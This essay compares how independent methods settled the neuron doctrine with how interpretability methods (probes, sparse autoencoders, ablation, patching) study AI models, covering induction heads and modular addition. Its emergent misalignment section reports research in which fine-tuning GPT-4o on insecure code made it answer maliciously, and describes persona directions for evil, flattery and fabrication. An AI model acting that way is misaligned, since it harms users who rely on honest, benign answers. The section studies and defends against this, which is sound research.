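| Embryos | Cells that start out separate stay separate | Hensen's bridges, and axons that arise from Gerlach's dendrite mesh | Fusion after a fiber reaches its target |
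| Injured nerves | Damage stops at the edge of a cell | Gerlach's network, in which neighboring cells merge | A network in which each cell body nourishes its own zone |
| Stained tissue | The stain reaches the end of the fiber | Golgi's network of axon branches, and Gerlach's | Held's fusion at the point of contact |
| Cell shape | The endings seen in stained tissue are real | Golgi's view that dendrites mainly feed the cell | One-way conduction through fused cells |
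| Reflexes | The barrier in the gray matter lies between cells | Networks that conduct freely in every direction | A barrier inside a continuous fiber |

The evidence in four of the table's five rows counts against Gerlach's network, but none of the five rules out Held's theory that an axon fuses with the next cell only at its tip. The first direct evidence against Held's theory came in 1951, when Eccles recorded from inside motor neurons. Most of the evidence in the table came from vertebrates, so it was of little use against Apáthy's reports on worms.

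The methods were not fully independent either, because the arguments from cell shape and from reflexes both relied on what anatomists had seen in stained tissue.

### What a shared fault does to the odds

An invented example gives a sense of how much this matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from historical data.

Suppose that each of five lines of evidence favors separate cells with probability 0.9 if the cells are separate, and with probability 0.3 if they are joined. Dividing 0.9 by 0.3 gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which means that one favorable result triples the odds that the cells are separate. Stegenga and Menon show that these ratios multiply if the results are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Five favorable results then multiply the odds by

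3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

Someone who started with even odds would end up more than 99 percent sure.

Now add a 10 percent chance of a shared fault that makes all five lines favor separate cells whatever the truth. The probability of five favorable results becomes

if the cells are separate: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.9^5) ≈ 0.631

if the cells are joined: 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3^5) ≈ 0.102

Dividing one by the other gives a factor of about 6, and the same person would be only 86 percent sure. Better methods would not raise the factor much. Even if all five were perfect apart from the shared fault, joined cells would still produce five favorable results one time in ten, so the factor cannot exceed 10.

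Adding more methods that have the same fault doesn't help much either:

| Lines that all agree | Factor if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 81 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 4.1 |

After the fourth line of evidence, further agreement among methods that share the fault weakens the case. Methods that are right nine times out of ten should sometimes disagree, so a long run of perfect agreement makes it more likely that the shared fault is producing it. A sixth line with the same fault would lower the factor from 6.2 to 5.7, while one without the fault would raise it to about 19.

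Methods can also fail to be independent even when they share no equipment or theory. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, in California. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 percent for the other suspects. Either clue alone makes a La Jolla suspect more likely. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance that the killer is from La Jolla from one half to one third. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, and nobody has shown that the nerve evidence behaved like this. But it does mean that techniques as different as timing a reflex and staining a cell are not automatically independent on a given question.

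### Three assumptions that the methods shared

Biologists had accepted for decades that plants and animals consist of cells. An anatomist who saw an axon stop against another cell therefore had some reason, even before looking closely, to report contact rather than fusion. Stegenga and Menon argue that a shared background theory does no harm if it is extremely well established, as the wave theory of light is, but can mislead if it is in doubt. Cell theory was secure for most tissues, but anatomists disputed whether it applied to nerve, so anyone who used it to settle an unclear case was assuming the answer to that dispute.

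Still, not everyone expected nerve cells to be separate. In the 1870s many anatomists believed in both cell theory and a nerve network, and Kölliker later gave up a network he had defended. Ramón y Cajal conceded that the idea of one continuous system had "a powerful attraction for even the most serene of spirits", because it was so simple. Prior belief could also affect how people interpreted what they saw, but not whether Harrison's fibers grew in a drop of lymph or whether cells disappeared from a guinea pig's facial nucleus.

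Reliance on Golgi's stain was a more serious problem. In his lecture, Cajal supported his findings with long lists of colleagues who had confirmed them, but if the stain itself is in doubt, six confirmations that use it may be little better evidence than one. Cajal saw that he needed more than his colleagues' confirmations, and he cited the "concordant revelations of several methods" as a reason for confidence.

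Golgi's stain mattered in several rows of the table. Cajal used it to find growth cones and infer the direction of signals, and Forel used it to interpret his injured nerves. But Wilhelm His had followed the growth of fibers with ordinary stains, Waller had studied cut nerves without a silver stain, and Harrison watched living tissue. A hidden fault in Golgi's stain would therefore have weakened the evidence about adult endings far more than the evidence from embryos and injuries.

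Methylene blue was the best check on the adult endings. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, repeats the philosopher William Bechtel's warning that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an old one, after which the two are no longer independent. Cajal came close to doing this when he adjusted Meyer's procedure until dendritic spines appeared. The baskets around Purkinje cells, which Dogiel also saw, are better evidence.

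The assumption that a fusion between cells would be visible limited the case most. If fusions were invisible, every stain would make the same error of showing fused cells as separate. This closely resembles the shared fault in the example, but it affects one version of the reticular theory much more than the others.

Suppose that "joined" covers two possibilities. Three quarters of its probability goes to networks large enough to see, and if such a network exists, each line of evidence has only a 0.1 probability of favoring separate cells. The remaining quarter goes to fusions too fine to see, and if those exist, each line has a 0.9 probability of favoring separate cells, the same as if the cells really are separate. The average is still 0.3, so one favorable result still triples the odds of separate cells. But five favorable results multiply those odds by only about 4, because after the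 first one, three quarters of the remaining probability of joined cells belongs to the fine fusions, which make favorable results just as likely as separate cells do. The five results multiply the odds of separate cells over a visible network by 59,049 but leave the odds of separate cells over an invisible fusion unchanged.

The real evidence was similarly uneven, strong against Golgi's network but very weak against Held's. Anyone who asked only whether "the reticular theory" had failed would have missed this difference.

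### When the evidence conflicts

These calculations assume that the methods agree, and Stegenga's main objection is that they usually don't. His example is how influenza spreads, which was unsettled when he wrote. Doctors who treated patients thought it spread only by close contact, because outbreaks rarely jumped long distances and staff seldom caught it without treating a patient at close range. Many virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air, based on mathematical models, some animal studies and a grounded airplane on which one passenger infected many others. Each side had several kinds of evidence, and Stegenga argues that scientists have no systematic way to weigh such different results. He also suspects that agreement is "easier to see in retrospect", because philosophers mostly study the history of successful theories.

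A table of five kinds of evidence for separate nerve cells leaves out the evidence against them. Apáthy saw threads crossing between cells, Dogiel described retinal cells that were joined, and when Gudden removed a rabbit's eye, the damage spread to the geniculate body. Around 1900 the evidence looked mixed enough that neither Hoche nor Verworn, in their surveys, defended the claim that adult neurons are separate.

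Stegenga calls robustness "worse than useless" in such cases. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* disputes this with lessons from clinical research, and the verdict does seem too harsh for the nerve evidence. Anatomists had no general rule for weighing stains, but they could sometimes find out why one had failed, as Cajal did with Meyer's and Bethe's. They then had good reason to discount particular results, whichever theory those results favored.

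Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* offers a more general answer, which does not require the methods to be independent. It starts with the botanist Robert Brown, who noticed in 1827 that pollen grains suspended in water jiggle. Brown first thought that only the large, cylindrical grains of one plant moved this way, but pollen of other shapes did too. To rule out a living force in the pollen, he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Decades later, physicists attributed the motion to molecules moving in the liquid.

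Brown's experiments were not at all independent. They shared the water and the way of suspending the particles, so if one was misleading, the others probably were too. Schupbach argues that they were valuable because each ruled out a particular rival explanation. On his account, a new method adds support if the favored hypothesis predicts the same result as before and a surviving rival predicts a different one.

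Several of the best experiments on nerve cells fit this description. If sheath cells made nerve fibers, removing them from a frog embryo would have left it without motor nerves. If fibers could form only along living bridges, none would have grown in clotted lymph. If dendritic spines were stray silver crystals, Cox's mercury stain would not have shown them. Schupbach's account also explains why Dogiel's methylene blue was stronger confirmation than Kölliker's repetition of Cajal's procedure.

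Conflicting results can be useful in the same way. Wimsatt points out that a mismatch between two instruments' results for the same object can reveal something about the instruments. When silver chromate and the neurofibril stains gave conflicting results, anatomists had to find out what each one colored and what it missed.

Schupbach does not fully answer Stegenga, because his account gives no rule for handling a rival hypothesis that one method rules out and another supports. It also depends on someone having a method that can tell the rival hypotheses apart. Anatomists knew exactly what Held was proposing, but for half a century they had no method for which his hypothesis and Cajal's predicted different results.

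### What the electron microscope showed

An electron microscope can easily resolve the gap at a synapse because electrons in its beam have a far shorter wavelength than light. According to *Advanced Fluorescence Protein-Based Synapse-Detectors*, Eduardo De Robertis and Sanford Palay independently made the first observations of synapses with one in 1954. Both published fuller accounts with colleagues in 1955. *Towards a Comprehensive Optical Connectome at Single Synapse Resolution via Expansion Microscopy* summarizes Palay's definition of the synapse: the two cells lie close together with a gap of about 20 nanometers, and the ending on the sending side contains mitochondria, which supply energy, and many tiny sacs called vesicles. Each cell has its own membrane, and neither the membranes nor the contents of the cells merge.

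Most of the field had accepted separate cells well before anyone took these pictures. This fits Parker's argument that new tools have played only a minor part in neuroscience's revolutions.

The electron microscope also revealed gap junctions, where the membranes of two cells come within a few nanometers of each other and narrow channels pass through both. Ions and small molecules can move through these channels directly from one cell into the next. Junctions like this explain the electrical transmission that Furshpan and Potter had recorded. The membranes do not merge, so the cells are still separate by the anatomists' definition, but their contents are not fully separate.

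Fused neurons do exist in comb jellies, transparent sea animals from one of the earliest-branching animal lineages. Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023), in *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems*, used electron microscopy to reconstruct the nerve net under the animal's skin in three dimensions. They found that its neurons share one continuous outer membrane, something like what Gerlach and Golgi had looked for in the brains of mammals.

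Nobody yet knows how common this fusion is. The commentary *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* points out that the animals had only just hatched and had a few dozen likely neurons, so the fusion might not last into adulthood or occur in other species. Comb jellies also have ordinary synapses. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* reports three fully reconstructed nerve-net neurons in a comb jelly's balance organ, with merging membranes and two to five nuclei each. The same block of tissue contained 396 synapses.

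*Alternative neural systems* lists other exceptions. In squid and their relatives, the fibers of several neurons fuse to form a giant axon, and *Velella*, a colonial relative of jellyfish, has fused nerve nets. But most nerve nets are not fused. *Revisiting nerve nets* reports that electron microscope studies have found specific synapses in them, and that the anatomist Peteya could diagram the connections in a tube anemone. These findings favor Schäfer, who had found separate fibers in jellyfish, over Bethe.

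| Question in dispute | What electron microscopy showed | How the earlier views did |
|---|---|---|
| Do nerve cells merge into a network that fills layers of the vertebrate brain? | No | Cajal was right; Gerlach and Golgi were wrong |
| Does an axon's ending fuse with the cell it rests on? | Not at ordinary synapses | Cajal was right and Held was wrong |
| Do the two cells touch? | No, a gap of about 20 nanometers separates them | Cajal was close, though he expected contact, perhaps through a cement |
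| Are the contents of neighboring nerve cells always separate? | No, gap junctions connect some of them | The neuron doctrine needs qualifying |
| Are nerve cells separate in every animal? | No, some fuse in comb jellies, squid and *Velella* | The doctrine fails as a universal rule, though Cajal allowed "some exceptions" |

Hoche and Verworn were also wrong about ordinary adult neurons because they had given considerable weight to the newest stains, a reasonable choice in 1900.

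A correct conclusion doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was good, either. Stegenga and Menon illustrate this with the discovery that genes are made of DNA. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can turn one type of bacterium into another. Critics replied that all six tests used the same purified extract, which could have contained up to 5 percent undetected protein. The conclusion was correct, but the critics had found a real weakness in the argument. Cajal, too, was right about Held without evidence that could show it.

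## Where independent methods have agreed about the inside of AI models

The gap between nerve cells was too small to see before electron microscopy, but researchers can record every number in an AI model, both during and after training, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They think the main obstacle to a theory of such models is their complexity rather than any difficulty in seeing inside them.

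Interpretability researchers lack a decisive way to tell which description of a computation is right. Anatomists knew that finding out whether a gap separated the two cells would settle the dispute between Cajal and Held. A complete printout of a network settles much less, because several descriptions can fit the same numbers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, therefore advise treating the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit (a group of parts that do a job together), as a hypothesis to test.

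### How researchers look inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. In a transformer, the standard design, most layers have two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP then processes each token separately. Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that control these steps. The activations are the numbers the model computes for a particular text.

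A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which models encoded properties of language that their task did not require.

Single artificial neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, so it can involve many neurons. Like a probe, an autoencoder only describes activity, so researchers have to change a feature to find out whether it affects the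 output.

Ablation means disabling part of a model, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value. If performance drops, the part matters, but the drop does not show what the part does.

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two texts and copy an activation from the first run into the second. Suppose the first text asks for the capital of France and the second asks for the capital of Italy. If copying a single activation changes the second answer from Rome to Paris, that activation probably carries information about the country. The result can depend on which second text the researchers choose and how they measure the change.

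Researchers can also study a model as it trains. They save copies at many points and check whether a component and an ability appear together, or they alter the training and see whether both change.

| Method | Closest historical counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A stain for one substance | Researchers must name the property in advance, so a probe cannot reveal an unexpected structure |
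| Sparse autoencoder | Golgi's stain, which picks a few cells out of a tangle | The cell exists before anyone stains it, while the features depend partly on how researchers train the autoencoder |
| Ablation | Cutting a nerve | The cut is exact and reversible, and nothing degenerates afterward |
| Activation patching | Loewi's transfer of fluid from one heart to another | Researchers choose exactly what to transfer, and can use the same model as donor and recipient |
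| Study of training | Embryology | Every part exists from the start and may change its job, and researchers can repeat the development with one change |

Forel cut one nerve and inferred where the cells ended from how far the damage spread. A researcher who ablates part of a model chooses that part's boundaries beforehand, so ablation can show that the part is important, but not that it is a natural unit in the way the neuron doctrine says a nerve cell is.

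Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanent damage to it caused only a temporary loss. Similarly, later parts of a model can partly make up for a missing attention head, so a small effect after an ablation is weak evidence that the head was unimportant.

### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

Language models predict the later tokens of a text better than the early ones, because they have more preceding text to use. Researchers call this in-context learning. Many also use the term for few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and the model completes a new one.

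Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that one kind of attention head, the induction head, is responsible for most in-context learning. An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model reaches "the Durs" again, the head makes "leys" more likely. A head in an earlier layer first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose record matches the current token, and raises the probability that this token comes next.

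Olsson and colleagues could work out this mechanism completely only in very small models. For larger ones they built an indirect case, which they compared to the way a neuroscientist studies development and injury. They trained 34 models and carried out more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Their measure of in-context learning was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They offered six lines of evidence:

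1. Timing: in models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, early in training. In the same period, the in-context learning score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump.
2. A changed design: a small alteration allows an induction head to work without a helper in an earlier layer. With it, one-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it sooner.
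3. Ablation: in small models that have attention heads but no MLPs, removing the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.
4. Range: in a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), some heads that copied literal text also matched words across English, French and German, or recognized more abstract patterns.
5. Mechanism: the weights of a two-layer model show how the heads find and copy a token, and the same mechanism could in principle match similar tokens as well as identical ones.
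6. Continuity: large and small models looked alike on all these measurements, so the same explanation might hold for both.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates its evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs. For the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, it rates the evidence as medium and correlational, because it includes no ablations of the full-scale models. It also notes that other mechanisms might form at the same point in training and cause part of the jump in in-context learning.

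Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested a rival explanation in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* Other researchers had found attention heads whose combined output, called a function vector, acts as a compact description of a task. Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads by a form of activation patching. They recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted it into prompts whose answers had been shuffled, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They did this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

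Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 percent of each kind. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the rest the groups overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. But a head that ranked high as one kind usually ranked fairly high as the other, so removing induction heads could accidentally remove some function-vector heads too. To prevent this, they kept the top heads of one kind when they removed the other. They tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks.

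| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the gain from longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads only | In models above 1 billion parameters, about the same as removing random heads | The larger of the two in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads only | A substantial drop, especially in larger models | The smaller of the two |

The last column uses the measure Olsson and colleagues chose. Much of the apparent conflict came from using one name for two abilities. Of the original six lines of evidence, the tests of timing, changed design and ablation all relied on the same measure, so their agreement could not show that it was a poor guide to few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues had explained how the two abilities differ but expected them to go together on average.

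Removing either kind of head did similar harm in the smallest of the 12 models, but the difference in harm grew with model size. The sixth line of evidence, continuity from small to large models, was therefore the least reliable for few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that a model might need the simpler induction mechanism to learn the more complex one, and that removing induction heads during training would be a good test of this.

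In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to running that test. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters but removed the training signal from tokens that it could have copied from earlier in the text, which was 31.7 percent of the total. The model developed one strong induction head, compared with 12 in a normally trained model, and was 66 percent less accurate at repeating random sequences. A third model, trained with the same amount of signal removed at random, still copied well, so the loss of signal alone did not explain the difference.

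The altered model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy. On 34 of these, its average accuracy was 19.5 percent, against 20.6 percent for the normal model. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples in the prompt, the altered model did better than the normal one, with 22.1 percent against 15.1. Function-vector heads also formed without the usual abrupt appearance of induction heads.

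This result resembles Harrison's experiment, in which motor nerves still grew after he removed the sheath cells from frog embryos. In both cases, two things that normally appear together turned out to be separable. Harrison's result was cleaner, though. Some pattern matching survived in the altered model, so a weak form of induction may still have helped. The accuracies were also low, and the main results came from one training run, with supporting runs that included a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters.

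Other studies also find that induction heads matter for some tasks and some models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token in artificial sequences no better than chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model still did somewhat better. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in some small models, removing the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying, but removing the MLP block in the same layer impaired it at least as much. The original idea concerned attention heads, so researchers could easily overlook an equally important MLP.

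*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labor as Yin and Steinhardt in three more models. One gained layers during training, and another ran the same layers repeatedly. Both relied on induction heads more than the third, an ordinary model, did. The balance between the two mechanisms therefore depends on a model's design as well as its size.

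Agreement among several methods established that induction heads exist, how they copy in small models, and that they produce most of the gain from longer text in small models without MLPs. It left open whether they are the main source of few-shot learning in larger models, and later evidence mostly suggests they are not.

### Two algorithms for adding on a circle

Modular addition is a much simpler task, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12).

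Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers mod 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The model soon memorized these pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly learned to add pairs it had never seen, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

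Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, which they call a frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines those of a and b using the standard formula

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c the score

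cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest, at 1, when c is the correct sum. One frequency is not enough to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is only one short of 113. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

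Four kinds of evidence supported this account. The weights and activations rose and fell in regular waves at a few frequencies. The last part of the network could be approximated with very little error using ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Of the 512 artificial neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

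They then used the algorithm to follow the network through training. The circular method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, well before the sudden improvement, which came as the network lost what it had memorized. This was a useful discovery about grokking but not an independent check on the algorithm, because the measurements were based on the assumption that the five frequencies were the ones that mattered.

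Zhong, Liu and colleagues soon found a second algorithm, described in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They compared two small transformers that added numbers mod 59. One had ordinary attention, like the network that Nanda and colleagues had studied, and the other gave every token the same attention weight. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with equal weights did not appear to add the angles.

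The Clock algorithm adds angles, which requires the network to multiply. The Pizza algorithm only averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies toward 2 o'clock, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies toward 8 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 4 (mod 12), and both midpoints lie on the same line through the center. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line.

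This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle average to a point at its center, where all the lines cross. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, but both end up there. The Pizza algorithm therefore gives a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues compared these formulas with the outputs of the network with constant attention, using one circle at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. Someone who knew only the Clock formula might have taken 75 percent as fairly good support for it. Finding the circles could not show which algorithm the network used, because both algorithms use them. Zhong and colleagues told the two apart by checking whether the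 scores depended on the distance between the two numbers, since the formulas make different predictions about this.

### One account of both algorithms

In 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proposed a single description of the Clock and the Pizza in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They based it on the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

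McCracken and colleagues argued that neurons of each frequency narrow down the answer in a way similar to the Chinese remainder theorem. A neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the correct sum. Unlike the theorem, this also works, approximately, when the modulus is prime, as with 59 or 113. They predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and confirmed this in transformers and in networks without attention. They tested the rest of the theory in networks with one to four layers. Replacing neurons with the simple waves that the theory describes usually left accuracy unchanged, although deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula after the first layer.

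This account is compatible with both the Clock and the Pizza, which it treats as two ways of carrying out the same plan, much as two programs can follow one method with different code. Whether the networks "use the same algorithm" then depends on how much detail "algorithm" covers. Similarly, Hoche and Verworn held nearly the same view of nerve cells in 1900 but disagreed about what "neuron doctrine" meant.

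In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, analyzing all the neurons of one frequency together at the first layer after attention. In both networks, the activity formed the flat disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 percent of the variation. Neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which had been thought to distinguish the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues had described it, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

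This is good evidence that the two networks start the calculation in the same way, but it does not by itself explain why their outputs differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured that difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the score for the right answer depends entirely on the distance between the two numbers. The networks' values were 0.17 and 0.85. The 2025 papers also come largely from the same researchers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

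The finding shared by every group has held up best. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same reliance on a few frequencies in a recurrent network, a different design that handles its inputs one after another. It confirms this by altering the weights. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies of modular addition that found numbers arranged in a circle. The agreement settles that small networks trained for this task can learn a general method based on circles rather than just store a table of answers. Researchers still dispute how the networks combine the two numbers, even though they can inspect every weight and test every possible pair.

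### Emergent misalignment

The third case concerns much larger models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. A model trained on similar code that the user had requested for a security class did not become malicious in this way.

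One explanation is that the training creates many separate bad habits. Another is that it strengthens a general trait the model could already represent, such as the character of a villain. In 2025, three groups used different methods to look for such a trait.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activity before and after harmful training. Several features had become more active. The one with the strongest effect, which they called the toxic persona feature, normally responded to text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them.

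Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, worked with Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model with public weights. In one misaligned version of the model, they subtracted the average activity during normal answers from the average during misaligned ones to get a single direction. Removing this direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in versions that had become misaligned through training on different data. This is the most direct evidence that different kinds of harmful training lead to the same internal change.

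Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors*, found their directions before any harmful training. They instructed two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to behave in an evil way or a good one, and took the difference in average activity between the evil and good conditions as the direction for evil. They found directions for flattery and for making things up in the same way. When they later trained the models on flawed data, movement along a direction closely tracked how strongly the model showed the matching trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. Steering the models along these directions could also reverse or prevent much of the change.

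The three results favor a general trait over a collection of separate habits, at least in these models after additional training on harmful or flawed data. The results are partly independent, because Wang and colleagues obtained their features without giving the autoencoder a description of misalignment, and Chen and colleagues did not need a misaligned model to find their direction. But Soligo and colleagues used nearly the same subtraction as Chen and colleagues, and all three groups looked for a direction that represents a trait.

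The agreement between the groups is also limited. They studied different models, whose internal directions cannot be compared number by number, so nobody has shown that the toxic persona feature and the direction in Qwen are the same thing. Wang and colleagues reported several relevant features, while Soligo and colleagues found that one direction accounted for most of the misalignment. Soligo and colleagues' simplest misaligned model had nine small added components, of which six contributed to general misalignment and two mainly affected misalignment on the subject of the training data.

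Later work by Soligo's group showed that narrow training does not have to produce a general trait. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), they trained a model to give bad medical advice while penalizing any change in its behavior on other subjects, and it learned to give bad advice only about medicine. The general solution, using the shared direction, was more efficient and more stable, which may be why ordinary training tends to find it.

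## Where interpretability methods share assumptions or disagree

The three groups that studied emergent misalignment all looked for a direction in the model's activity that represents a trait, so part of their agreement came from asking the question in the same way. Researchers often apply different interpretability methods to the same activations and judge them by the same few scores, so one fault can affect several results at once. In the invented example about nerve cells, even a small chance of a shared fault removed most of the value of agreement.

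Anatomists could only guess how likely such faults were, but AI researchers can often measure them. They can repeat a method from a different starting point, or test it on an untrained network or on one they built so that they already know how it works.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation standing. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Simpler logic gates can do this in more than one way:

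(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both formulas always give the same answer but take different steps to reach it. To explain the network, a researcher has to find out which steps it takes.

The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could check every possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, the average circuit allowed about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations with perfect scores.

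Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they change one step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms this way. Both matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Preferring simpler circuits did not narrow these to a single interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

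These totals somewhat overstate the problem, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. The networks were also far simpler than a language model. But a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in bigger models should show why.

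Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network can use any explanation that works. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations agree on them. But two explanations of a language model may fit every test so far and still predict different behavior on prompts that nobody has tried. Safety researchers often care most about those prompts.

### The same method with a different starting point

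A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed the seed between runs and kept the model, the data and the order of the data the same. They paired up the features from two runs and measured how similar the directions in each pair were, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. They counted a pair as the same feature if it scored at least 0.7 for both the direction that detects the feature and the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction.

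In Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 percent of them. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 percent. Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Autoencoders that find different features could still be finding real ones. Two slides stained with Golgi's method also show different cells, because the stain marks only a few each time. If autoencoders sample real features in the same way, nearly every feature should turn up again as researchers add more runs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, and about 35 percent of the features in a given run still appeared in no other run. That share was falling slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. Sampling therefore doesn't seem to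 explain all of the differences between runs.

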